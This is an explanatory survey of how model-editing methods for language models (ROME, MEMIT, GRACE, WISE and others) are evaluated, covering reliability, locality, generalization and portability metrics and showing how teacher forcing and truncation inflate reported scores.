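# Evaluation metrics for model editing: reliability, locality and side effects on subgroups

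## What model editing is and what its evaluation must show

Model editing means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it gives a new answer to a chosen set of inputs and behaves as before on everything else. The inputs might be questions that a language model answers wrongly or photographs that an image classifier mislabels. Each such change is an *edit*, which turns the *pre-edit model* into the *post-edit model*.

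An evaluation has to test both halves of that definition, because either is easy to satisfy alone. An edit can easily force a new answer if it is free to change other behavior, and it can easily preserve other behavior by changing almost nothing.

### Why people edit instead of retraining

Retraining a large model on corrected data costs too much to do for every mistake. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of LLaMA, a language model whose training took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and cost over 2.4 million dollars. New mistakes also keep turning up, and some correct answers become outdated. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained in 2019 that might still give a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as the British prime minister.

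A simple workaround is to keep a lookup table that overrides the model on inputs it is known to get wrong. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *Editable Neural Networks* that this fails when someone rephrases the question or photographs the object from another angle. Adjusting the model's internal numbers (its *parameters*, or *weights*) can correct one answer but spoil others, because in most networks every prediction depends on all the weights.

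### One edit and its scope

QAEdit is a set of 19,249 edits that Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built from three existing collections of factual questions. One entry concerns the photographer Grete Stern:

- Edit prompt: "To whom was Grete Stern married?"
- Target answer: "Horacio Coppola"
- Rephrased prompt: "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- Unrelated question: "When was the clock tower built in London?", with the answer "1859"

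The edit prompt and target come from the original question collections. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the rephrasing. Yang and colleagues drew the clock tower question at random from an older test set. They score a model only on the entries it got wrong before editing, so each edit corrects an error. For Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, that left 12,715 entries.

The *edit scope*, a term from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), is the set of inputs whose answers should change because of the edit. Questions about Stern's spouse are in scope however they are worded, and questions about the London clock tower are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues call the difficult cases near the boundary *hard in-scope* and *hard out-of-scope* inputs. "True or false: Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola" is hard in-scope because the right answer is "true"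 and not a name. "To whom was Frida Kahlo married?" is hard out-of-scope because it looks almost identical to the edit prompt, but its answer must stay Diego Rivera. The QAEdit entry has neither kind of input.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, put the aim into a formula that much later work follows. Write $f$ for the pre-edit model, $f'$ for the post-edit model, $x_e$ for the edit prompt and $y_e$ for the target answer. With $I$ for the in-scope inputs and $O$ for the out-of-scope ones, the ideal is:

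$$f'(x) = y_e \ \text{ for every } x \in I, \qquad f'(x) = f(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in O$$

The first half is too simple, as the true-or-false question shows. It holds for rephrasings, where the answer is always the target, but not for consequences of the edit, where the right answer is different. The correct line between $I$ and $O$ may also be unknown or ambiguous, as Mitchell and colleagues concede. In practice, whoever writes the test questions decides where it falls.

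### Tokens and next-token probabilities

An image classifier computes a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest. A language model's answer is harder to score because the model generates it one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", for instance, a good model gives "Seattle" a high probability. To produce a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Picking the most probable token every time is called *greedy decoding*.

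The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the post-edit model gives "Horacio" a probability of 0.6 after the Stern question and "Coppola" a probability of 0.9 after "Horacio". The full name then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A real model may split the name into more pieces. If the model starts with a different first name, the 0.9 no longer applies, and the error carries forward into the rest of the answer.

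An evaluator can also test an edit without generating text, by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. This test is weaker because a third answer may be more probable than both. For example, if the edited model assigns 0.30 to "Horacio Coppola", 0.20 to its old wrong answer and 0.35 to a third name, the edit passes, but a user who asks the question may well get the third name.

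### The main families of method

Editing methods differ mainly in where they store the new answer. The simplest is *fine-tuning*, which continues training the model on the new facts. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) reports that unconstrained fine-tuning made the language model BERT forget facts that the edit was not meant to change, even when only one layer of the network could change. To limit this forgetting, the paper uses *constrained fine-tuning*, which caps how far each weight can move from its original value.

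Learned editors replace the fixed cap with a second network that computes the weight update. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained one to predict updates that alter a fact without changing other predictions. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, uses small auxiliary networks to turn the update from ordinary fine-tuning into a more local one.

Locate-then-edit methods first look for where the model stores a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, ROME. The researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of a subject's name, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The decisive states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, and ROME writes the new fact into one of those layers. Its successor MEMIT,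 introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

The last family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new components to the model. GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, keeps a list of edits and applies one only when the internal representation of a new input falls within a set distance of a stored representation. *WISE* (2024) keeps edits in a side memory and uses a router to decide which queries go there. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) adds one neuron for each mistake.

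*Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts all of these into methods that modify the model's parameters and methods that preserve them. The split suggests where an evaluator should look for damage. Altered weights are also used to answer unrelated questions, so damage can appear anywhere. A stored edit causes damage when it is applied to the wrong input. In GRACE, increasing the starting distance setting makes edits carry over to more wordings but also interfere with more unrelated inputs.

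### Where the requirements came from

In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues set out three requirements for editing, working with image classifiers and translation systems. *Reliability* meant that the edit succeeds, *locality* meant that it changes other predictions as little as possible, and *efficiency* meant that it needs little time and memory. They did not require an edit to work on rephrased inputs, although they argued for editing partly because lookup tables fail on them.

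A year later, De Cao and colleagues added the missing requirement, *consistency*, which means that an edit to one question should also change the answers to its paraphrases. Their other terms can mislead readers today. In their paper, "reliability" covers both changing the fact and leaving the rest unchanged, and "generality" means that a method works on models not specially trained for editing. The MEND paper, by Mitchell and colleagues, gave reliability, locality and generality their current meanings.

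Yao and colleagues then argued that rephrasings were too easy a test. Many were made by automatically translating a question into another language and back, which often changes little more than the wording. They added *portability*, the model's ability to use the edited fact in questions that need a further step, such as a question that refers to the subject by another name or asks about the relation in reverse.

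| Work | Year | New answer on the edited input | New answer on rephrasings | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinitsin and colleagues | 2020 | reliability | – | locality |
| De Cao and colleagues | 2021 | reliability | consistency | reliability |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 2021 | reliability | generality | locality |
| Meng and colleagues | 2022 | efficacy | generalization | specificity |
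| Yao and colleagues | 2023 | reliability | generalization | locality |

*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that edits by adding text to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, but it still defines success by reliability, generality and specificity. Its "generality" includes answers that depend logically on the edited fact, which is most of what portability was meant to cover.

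Two papers that use the same terms disagree about out-of-scope predictions. De Cao and colleagues want these predictions to stay the same whether or not they were right, since the people running a system may have already tested and analysed them. *Transformer-Patcher* requires the post-edit model to stay accurate on them. The two standards differ when the pre-edit model was wrong. If it dated the clock tower to 1843 and the post-edit model gives the correct date, 1859, the first standard counts the change as a failure and the second counts it as a correct answer.

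### The two standard test sets

Most published results rest on two collections of edits, zsRE and CounterFact. The first, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began in 2017 as a question-answering dataset. De Cao and colleagues adopted it for editing because it came with paraphrases written by people. The MEND paper later added an unrelated question to each record, picked at random. A typical record concerns the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank:

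- the question, "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", with the answer "1958"
- one rephrasing, which asks for the year of the tank's launch
- one unrelated question, about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, with its answer

The name zsRE can refer to different tasks in different papers. De Cao and colleagues took their targets from the model's own runner-up answers, to which it already assigned fairly high probability. Meng and colleagues evaluated ROME on a version in which every target is true.

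Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder. Its 21,919 records all ask for something false, on the reasoning that a model starts out giving false statements a low probability, so that a success reflects a real change. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains:

- the edit prompt, the true answer and the false target
- two paraphrases of the prompt
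- ten *neighbourhood prompts* about other organisations that really are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent
- openings for the model to continue freely, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including"

The dataset also supplies reference texts, in this case about things that really are in Glasgow, to compare with the model's output. A false target has its own drawback, because its scope is hard to settle. For example, nobody can say for certain whether a Gazi University in Glasgow would still teach in Turkish.

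The important difference between CounterFact and zsRE is CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, which are about subjects similar to the edited one. A careless edit is most likely to affect similar subjects, and a random question will rarely detect that. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, by plain fine-tuning, its accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions fell from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, the same kind of editing reduced the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the model still preferred the true answer from 78.1% to 40.4%. The tests use different scoring rules, so the sizes of the drops are not strictly comparable, but an evaluator with only the zsRE result would have judged the edits nearly harmless.

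### The questions an evaluator has to answer

Neither sample record has a field for the gender, nationality or language of the people an answer concerns, so an evaluator cannot tell from a score averaged over such records whether the damage is spread evenly. Early evidence suggested that it might not be. When Sinitsin and colleagues edited an ordinary classifier of small pictures with ten classes, most of the added error fell on images from the class that the edited picture had belonged to before the edit. A small group contributes little to an overall average, so its accuracy can fall a lot while the average barely changes.

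That leaves an evaluator with six questions. The order matters, because side effects are hardly worth measuring for an edit that did not take.

1. Does the post-edit model give the intended answer to the edited input when it has to produce that answer by itself?
2. Does the new answer carry over to rephrasings, and do its consequences follow?
3. Do out-of-scope answers stay as they were, including those closest to the edit?
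4. Do the model's general abilities survive, both after one edit and after hundreds?
5. Who bears the side effects? Is the damage thin and even, or does it fall on one subgroup?
6. Given all of this, is the edit good enough to keep?

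## Checking that the edit worked

Reliability is the share of edits that succeed. Researchers disagree about how to define success, and the same edited model can score close to 100% or close to zero depending on the definition.

### The scoring rules, from loosest to strictest

Take the Grete Stern question again. Suppose the pre-edit model answered "Walter Peterhans", who was Stern's photography teacher and not her husband, and suppose it still does after the edit. The probabilities below are invented, and each name counts as one token:

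- After the question, "Walter" has probability 0.50 and "Horacio" 0.40.
- After "Walter", "Peterhans" has probability 0.60.
- After "Horacio", "Coppola" has probability 0.90.

"Horacio Coppola" therefore has probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, up from 0.02 before the edit, and "Walter Peterhans" has 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Greedy decoding still produces "Walter Peterhans", because "Walter" is the most probable first token, so a user sees the same answer as before the edit.

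The loosest common rule is *efficacy success*, the standard measure on CounterFact. An edit passes if the post-edit model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one:

$$\text{efficacy success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[P'(y_i \mid x_i) > P'(y_i^{\text{old}} \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of edits, $P'$ is the probability under the post-edit model, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Since 0.36 is more than 0.30, the Stern edit passes.

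Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use a graded measure instead. Their *rewrite score* is the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest rise possible. With $P$ for the pre-edit model:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P'(y_e \mid x_e) - P(y_e \mid x_e)}{1 - P(y_e \mid x_e)}$$

The rewrite score divides the gain by the room for improvement to make scores comparable across facts, since an answer that starts at 0.60 can gain at most 0.40. The Stern edit scores (0.36 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.35. But an edit that raises an answer from 0.60 to 0.74 also scores 0.35, even though the model already gave the right answer. The score measures how far the edit moved the model, so it doesn't show where the model ended up.

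*Token match* is the fraction of positions in the answer at which the model's most probable token is the right one. For a target with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ and model choices $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_L$:

$$\text{token match} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_j = y_j\right]$$

The score depends on whether the model is given the correct earlier tokens or continues from its own. Under *teacher forcing*, the evaluator supplies the correct tokens, and the Stern edit scores 0.5 because "Coppola" is the top choice after "Horacio". If the model continues from its own tokens, it gets both names wrong and the edit scores 0.

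*Exact match* allows no partial credit. *LOKI* (2026), which introduces an editing method of that name, defines reliability in this form:

$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

The most demanding common test uses free generation, in which the edited model writes its answer unaided until it stops. A second language model, called the *judge model*, then receives the question, the target and the answer, and marks the answer correct or incorrect. Reliability is the share of answers marked correct.

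| Rule | What happens with "Walter Peterhans" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy success | 0.36 for the new answer beats 0.30 for the old | 1 |
| Rewrite score | the new answer gained 0.34 of a possible 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Token match, teacher forcing | first name wrong, surname right | 0.5 |
| Token match, own tokens | both names wrong | 0 |
| Exact match | the answer differs from the target | 0 |
| Free generation with a judge | the judge marks the answer incorrect | 0 |

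The order is only rough near the strict end. "Stern married Horacio Coppola" fails exact match but satisfies a judge. If the evaluator cuts the output after two tokens, "Horacio Coppola" followed by a false sentence about him passes exact match, but a judge who sees the whole text may reject it.

### Teacher forcing step by step

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes teacher forcing as a single pass over the question and the correct answer together. For the Stern edit it goes like this:

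1. The evaluator joins the question and the target into one text, ending in "Horacio Coppola".
2. The model processes the whole text once. At each position it computes probabilities for the next token, given the text that actually stands before that position.
3. Right after the question, the top choice is "Walter". This is wrong.
4. At the next position the preceding token is "Horacio", because the evaluator put it there. The top choice is "Coppola", which is right.
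5. One position out of two is right, so the score is 0.5.

Teacher forcing replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next, so a mistake can't affect later predictions. Ordinary generation doesn't include this correction (step 4). If the model picks "Walter", it continues from "Walter", and the answer is still wrong even if the continuation fits that name.

Teacher forcing comes from training, where the correct text is available and the model can learn from every position. In a test, it gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer as it predicts each next one.

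Teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens, inflates scores only when the metric gives partial credit. If the model's top choice is right at every position under teacher forcing, greedy decoding from the same prompt produces the same tokens, because each correct token gives the next position the same context the evaluator would have supplied. An all-or-nothing score is therefore the same with or without teacher forcing, as long as the evaluator cuts the output at the target's length. Averaging over positions gives wrong answers partial credit, and longer answers can get more of it. If a model is right at 90% of positions, independently of each other, its teacher-forced token match is 0.90, but only 0.9⁵ = 59% of its five-token answers are entirely right.

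An unedited model also gets credit under teacher forcing. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 zsRE edits before making them. It already scored 45.7% under teacher forcing, compared with 18.1% for exact match on its own output. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, ran a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with new answers that are mostly false, such as Indonesia for the country where jazz began. The unedited model scored 0.20 on one test set and 0.33 on the other. A teacher-forced reliability of 0.5 may therefore be only a little better than no edit, and readers can't tell unless the paper reports the pre-edit score.

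### The usual test against ordinary use

Yang and colleagues measured how much these choices matter together. They split a reliability test into four parts and compared the usual setting of each part with one closer to real use:

| Part of the test | Usual test | Real-world test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the bare question | the question after a task instruction |
| Generation | teacher forcing | the model's own tokens |
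| Truncation | cut at the target's length | stop at a full stop, line break or end marker |
| Metric | token match | a judge model, GPT-4o-mini |

The task instruction is mild: "Please answer the question:", with the question marked "Q:" and the answer space "A:". The researchers tested five methods already described here (MEND, ROME in a refined version, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains on the target answer alone. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, so no edit could interfere with another. MEND does not fit the architecture of Llama-3-8b, which leaves 17 pairs of method and model. Each cell gives reliability on QAEdit under the usual test, then under the real-world test:

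| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 → 0.611 | 1.000 → 0.562 | 1.000 → 0.560 |
| MEND | 0.942 → 0.333 | 0.903 → 0.544 | – |
| ROME | 0.955 → 0.585 | 0.845 → 0.555 | 0.987 → 0.691 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 → 0.552 | 0.850 → 0.563 | 0.967 → 0.649 |
| GRACE | 0.983 → 0.012 | 0.991 → 0.018 | 0.999 → 0.018 |
| WISE | 0.998 → 0.216 | 0.979 → 0.024 | 0.910 → 0.121 |

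The often-quoted 38.5% is the average of the six real-world scores on Llama-2-7b-chat. Over all 17 pairs, the average falls from 95.6% to 38.9% with one edit at a time. After a thousand successive edits, it is far lower.

The change of test accounts for most of the gap. The same change lowers the average on zsRE from 95.6% to 43.8% and on CounterFact from 96.5% to 55.7%. QAEdit may also be a harder dataset, since it consists of questions the models had failed, but this accounts for only a small part of the fall. CounterFact's average probably falls least because many of its targets are a single word, so the model has fewer words to get wrong.

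The change of test also reorders the methods. On Llama-3-8b, the usual test puts GRACE slightly ahead of ROME, but in the real-world test ROME gets more than two thirds of the questions right and GRACE fewer than one in fifty. The usual score also gives almost no basis for choosing a method, because all six methods score between 0.929 and 1.000 on Llama-2-7b-chat.

### Which part of the test causes the inflation

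To separate the four parts, Yang and colleagues took 3,000 QAEdit items and Llama-3-8b and changed one setting at a time. Their results can be arranged as a staircase from the usual test to the real-world one, where each row keeps the changes above it:

| Change | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Add the task instruction | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
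| Use the model's own tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Replace token match with a judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

ROME ends at 0.556 here, compared with 0.691 on the full set, so the size of each drop is more informative than the final score. Excluding GRACE, adding the instruction lowers scores by about 6 points on average, using the model's own tokens by 15, using the judge by 8, and letting the model stop naturally by 25. Yang and colleagues also identify teacher forcing and truncation as the two main causes of the gap. Both depend on the target answer, which is unavailable for real questions.

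The size of each step depends on the order of the steps, because the parts interact. With the bare question, dropping teacher forcing hardly changes the scores. FT-M stays at 1.000 and ROME falls from 0.985 to 0.967, as the argument about partial credit predicts for answers that are correct from start to finish. Natural stopping then lowers scores sharply. On the bare question, with a judge marking the answers, FT-M falls from 1.000 to 0.202 and WISE from 0.700 to 0.046 when the output is no longer truncated.

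The edited model begins with the right answer but keeps generating text. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the target, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting the output at the target's length hides this extra text. The task instruction makes the model less likely to start correctly but more likely to stop, which is why FT-M scores 0.528 with the instruction and 0.202 without it.

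The real-world score counts both wrong answers and right answers followed by unwanted text as failures. When a model edited by FT-M, ROME or MEMIT is given the instruction and generates from its own tokens, and a judge sees only the output up to the target's length, the model opens with the right answer 70% to 78% of the time. It gives a clean, complete answer only a little over half the time. Whether the difference should count against the edit depends partly on policy. The judge's instructions class a repeated answer as incorrect, but a developer could strip simple repetition with a few lines of code. The April Fools' answer is harder to excuse because the extra words make it false.

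### Why GRACE and WISE fall furthest

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text that follows a correct answer. The stepwise results suggest that this explanation fits WISE better than GRACE. WISE keeps most of its score when the instruction is added (0.838), but falls to 0.592 when the model must use its own tokens and to 0.108 when the output is no longer truncated.

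GRACE fails earlier than the other methods. Adding a four-word instruction pushes many inputs out of range of its stored edits, and its score drops from 0.998 to 0.412 even with teacher forcing. Some of that 0.412 may be partial credit that an unedited model would also get, because the score falls to 0.036 once the model has to use its own tokens. Natural stopping can then lower it very little further. On the bare question, where the edit does apply, natural stopping lowers GRACE's score from 0.992 to 0.301, a problem it shares with the other methods.

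The comparison covers only these two methods that leave the original weights unchanged, on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is too narrow to show that such methods cannot work. Yang and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof that the usual evaluation is flawed, not as a full survey of methods.

### Probability scores on a model that cannot answer

The widest gap between scoring by probability and scoring by generation appears in Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. They let the edited model write up to 50 tokens and count a success only if the text contains the new answer and leaves out the old one. They then compared this with efficacy success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits:

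| Method | New answer more probable | New answer generated, old one absent |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 51.5% | 1.8% |
| IKE | 68.8% | 0.4% |

MEND's score of 51.5% more likely reflects a broken model than an edit that works half the time. Choosing between two answers at random would score 50%, and MEND's other two probability scores are 49.3% for rephrasings and 50.1% for similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. A model that no longer distinguishes the two answers would score about 50% on all three. On CounterFact, the 51.5% can look like an improvement because the unedited model prefers the old answer nearly every time.

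That explanation does not work for IKE, which edits through the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. With IKE, the new answer usually became more probable than the old one, but the model almost never gave it without also mentioning the old one. EMMET, a locate-then-edit method, showed the same pattern on zsRE, scoring 57.7% by the probability rule and 0.1% by generation.

The strict rule catches answers that start correctly and then revert to the original fact. After an edit changed the language understood in Colombia to English, the model wrote "English" but a sentence later gave Spanish as the official language. But the rule can also be too harsh, because a string rule cannot tell a reversion from a harmless mention of the original answer. Another edit changed the continent of Melilla, a Spanish city on the African coast, to Europe. The model answered "Europe, and is located in the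 northernmost part of Africa", and then placed Melilla in Africa again. A third edit changed an actor's mother tongue from French to Dutch. The model answered "Dutch" and added that the actor had a good understanding of French, which does not contradict the edit.

Park and colleagues also placed a short sentence before the edit prompt to remind the model of the old answer. For example, if an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, a sentence about the iPhone can make the model answer "Apple" again. MEMIT succeeded on 90.9% of edits without an added sentence, 72.7% after a sentence with a word related to the old answer, and 46.4% after a sentence that contained the old answer itself. In a separate test with a 10-token limit, moving the related sentence into the user's turn of a chat lowered MEMIT's success from 86.5% to 73.9%. Most reliability tests use the edit prompt alone,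 so they measure edits under the most favourable of these conditions.

### What the looser rules are good for

The obvious argument for teacher forcing is that it takes less compute. It needs one pass through the model per answer, while free generation needs one pass per token plus a call to the judge. Testing 17 pairs of method and model on 10,000 zsRE records would give the judge 170,000 answers to mark, not counting rephrased prompts.

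Graded scores also capture changes that a pass-or-fail rule misses. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit works best in the layer where causal tracing (the scramble-and-restore procedure behind ROME) locates the fact. ROME's average rewrite score on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 99% at its default layer, so a pass-or-fail measure would have left almost no variation between facts to study. Using the graded score on 652 facts, they found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success and that adding the tracing result explained another 0.1 percentage points.

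For someone developing a method, a rise from 0.02 to 0.36 on the Stern question is useful news, since a slightly stronger edit might tip the answer over. Gu and colleagues report such a quantity, the *likelihood margin*, next to three other scores. It is the logarithm of the new answer's probability minus the logarithm of the old one's, both under the post-edit model. They tested AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method, and two learned editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit:

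| Method | Teacher forcing | Exact match, own tokens | Judge model | Likelihood margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | – |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 14.40 |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 8.17 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 2.95 |

A margin of 2.95 means the new answer is typically about 19 times as probable as the old one, and a margin of 14.40 means it is nearly two million times as probable. Under teacher forcing, the corresponding scores differ by only 6 points. The margin is a poor guide to what the model writes, though. RLEdit's margin is far larger than UltraEdit's, but the judge's scores for the two differ by only 2 points.

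A probability rule is safer if it requires the whole answer to have a probability above one half. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so every token must also have a probability above one half. Each token is therefore the most likely choice at its step, and greedy decoding will produce the answer. *LOKI* uses such a threshold, set at 0.8, in one of its generalization tests. Even with this threshold, the model may keep generating text after the answer.

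### Weaknesses of exact match and of judge models

Exact match counts correct answers as errors if they are worded differently from the target, for example with a synonym, a date in another format or a full sentence in place of a name. It is also useless for long targets, so *LOKI* switches to perplexity, a measure of how improbable the target text is to the model, when the edit has to correct a whole passage.

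A common fix is to accept any output that contains the target string. Jung and colleagues score free generation this way, but the rule can accept bad answers. In one of their examples, after 1,000 edits with WISE, the model gave the citizenship of the film director Frank R. Strayer as "Canada Canada Canada Canada Canada", which counts as a success because it contains the target string. They therefore also used GPT-4o as a judge. Their own method's reliability was 0.937 under teacher forcing, 0.830 by string search and 0.775 by GPT-4o's judgment.

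A judge can recognise paraphrased answers, and Yang and colleagues found that its marks agreed with human judgement better than exact match did. Gu and colleagues object that the judge is expensive, that its marks depend heavily on the wording of its instructions, and that it may have to read up to 512 tokens of output to check a target of fewer than five. Their table partly supports this. The judge gives AlphaEdit a higher score than exact match does (84.4% against 78.0%) and RLEdit a much lower one (58.9% against 72.5%). Extra text after the answer is one likely reason, but the scores alone cannot show whether the judge marked down real errors or just length.

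There is also no standard judge. The papers discussed here use GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with different instructions, so a judged score of 60% in one paper is not the same measurement as 60% in another. Publishing the judge's instructions and checking a sample of its marks by hand makes a score easier to interpret, but still not comparable across papers.

Any rule based only on the answer to the edit prompt can also miss edits that fail when the question is asked in another format. Gu and colleagues found that some edited models generated the new answer when asked, but chose the old one when a multiple-choice question offered both.

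### How far practice had changed by late 2026

Some papers now score only freely generated answers, using a language model as the judge. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for every method it compares, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. It limits ordinary chat models to 50 tokens and models that reason at length before answering to 1,024. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) replaces the correct-or-incorrect mark with a scale from 0 to 5. The judge must give a short reason before each score and choose the lower score when in doubt. An answer that begins from the edited fact and then retracts it gets 0. The paper checks the judge's scores against human ratings. The scale recovers some of the gradation of the probability rules while still marking what the model wrote.

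Others report scores from the old and new tests side by side, which is more useful than either alone. Jung and colleagues do so after long sequences of edits. AlphaEdit's reliability on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drops from 0.912 under teacher forcing to 0.604 in free generation, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.986 to 0.201. On Qwen it scores higher on rephrased questions (0.389) than on the edit prompts. A probable cause is that the edit prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "jazz was created in the country of", which fit badly into the test's question-and-answer layout, while the rephrasings are proper questions.

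Papers also commonly change only part of the usual evaluation. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model continue from its own tokens, so errors can spread, but it fixes the answer's length to that of the target and reports token match, so it can't detect a failure to stop. On CounterFact, where the usual rule only compares two probabilities, *HiEdit* (2026) adds a stricter check that the target's tokens are the model's top choices.

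Some papers keep the old test. *KLOD* (2026) follows the teacher-forced protocol of EasyEdit, a widely used editing toolkit, and scores individual tokens. It adds a separate check on targets of more than one token, in which every position must be right. By the argument about partial credit, this check gives the same result as greedy generation cut at the target's length, so it removes the inflation due to teacher forcing but leaves the problem of stopping. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) keeps the standard metrics "for direct comparison with prior model editing work". This is understandable, because a new method that scores 0.6 under free generation would look worse than an older one that scores 0.95 under teacher forcing, even if it were better. But it also means that new methods are still compared against inflated scores.

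## Checking rephrasings, consequences and opposite questions

An edit can succeed on the prompt used to make it but fail on every other question about the same fact. Evaluators therefore also reword the question, ask about consequences of the new fact, and ask questions to which the new answer would be wrong.

### Rephrased questions

Generalization is reliability measured on rephrasings. If $R_i$ is the set of rephrasings of edit $i$, then:

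$$\text{generalization} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{x \in R_i}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(x) = y_i\right]$$

Failed edits also lower the generalization score, so it is hard to interpret without the reliability score. When Gu and colleagues scored the models' own output by exact match, AlphaEdit reached 67.8% on rephrasings and UltraEdit 49.2%. Both scores were about 10 points lower than on the edit prompts, so UltraEdit's lower generalization comes from edits that had already failed on the original wording.

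The score also depends on who or what wrote the rephrasings. Translating a question into another language and back is easy, but Yao and colleagues object that it usually keeps the subject's name and rewords only the relation. Templates such as "the capital of X" and "X's capital" keep the meaning exact, but they produce only a few forms of question for each relation. A language model can write more varied questions, but it may change the meaning, so someone has to check its output.

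Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, varied the format of their test questions as well as the wording. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, contains more than 6,000 questions that one of three models had answered wrongly, so reliability before editing is zero. GPT-4o wrote the test questions and the researchers inspected them. To test generalization, they used rephrasings, multiple-choice questions, reversed questions, and two groups of yes-or-no questions, one where the right answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". Scoring these two groups separately shows whether a model answers "yes" to everything.

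The unedited models scored above zero on every question type. Huang and colleagues conclude that whether a model makes a factual error depends on how someone asks. Guessing is another likely cause of these scores, at least on yes-or-no questions. Either way, edited models should be compared with the unedited model. GRACE scored below it on every type, despite having nearly the best reliability. Putting the new fact in the prompt was the only method that raised generalization more than slightly.

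### Another name, the reverse question and one more step

Portability has a similar formula, but each question has its own right answer. With $P_i$ for the question-and-answer pairs that test the consequences of edit $i$:

$$\text{portability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{(x,y) \in P_i}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(x) = y\right]$$

Yao and colleagues introduced three tests:

- **Another name for the subject.** An edit about the United Kingdom should also work for a question about the UK.
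- **The reversed relation.** After the Grete Stern edit, the answer to "Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?" should be Stern. This works only for relations that pair one thing with one other.
- **One more step.** If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, Humphrey's city as a student should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor.

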